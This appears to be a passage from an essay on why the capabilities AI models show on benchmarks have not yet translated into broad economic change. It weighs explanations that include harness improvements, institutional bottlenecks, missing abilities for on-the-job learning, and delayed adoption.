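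Thompson had also written that Claude Opus 4.5 became compelling because of changes to Claude Code, the harness around it, rather than the model's release. This is compatible with METR's results for the same harness, because METR tested without a user and Thompson was judging how useful the model was to people. A harness can close part of the deployment gap without revealing any ability that testers had missed.

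Unused ability could also mean that every model's effects will be slow. In 2026 Noah Smith wrote in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that AGI "is certainly here", yet he saw no significant disruption to employment and only fairly good productivity growth. He quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blames bottlenecks such as governance. If she is right, the same bottlenecks would slow a better model's effects too. Smith also discusses several people's view that intelligence has diminishing returns, because many important outcomes are too unpredictable for a smarter forecaster to do much better than people already do. He thinks AI could still raise productivity greatly, because companies can run as many copies as their computers allow.

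The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thought large companies were failing to transform their work because it was "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor" out of the models of the time, and doubted that stodgy managers were the reason. If a model can do a task in a demonstration but can't learn a job over months, its benchmark scores overstate how useful it would be to an employer. The deployment gap would then partly reflect missing abilities, and AGI would be further away than the scores suggest. Models have improved a great deal since June 2025, so his description may no longer fit, but firms may still have good reasons to hold back.

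Aschenbrenner accepted that firms would have to do a lot of tedious work to fit early models into their routines. He thought this might take longer than building a system that needed no such work, which a company could hire like a remote worker. The economic effects could then arrive late and all at once, after several years in which existing abilities seemed to make little difference.

These explanations predict different things if models stop improving for a while. If people have only been slow to learn how to use the models, use and productivity should keep rising. If the models lack something the work requires, both should level off early. If the obstacles are rules, approvals and physical bottlenecks, gains should come in the places that remove them, and a better model should change little elsewhere.
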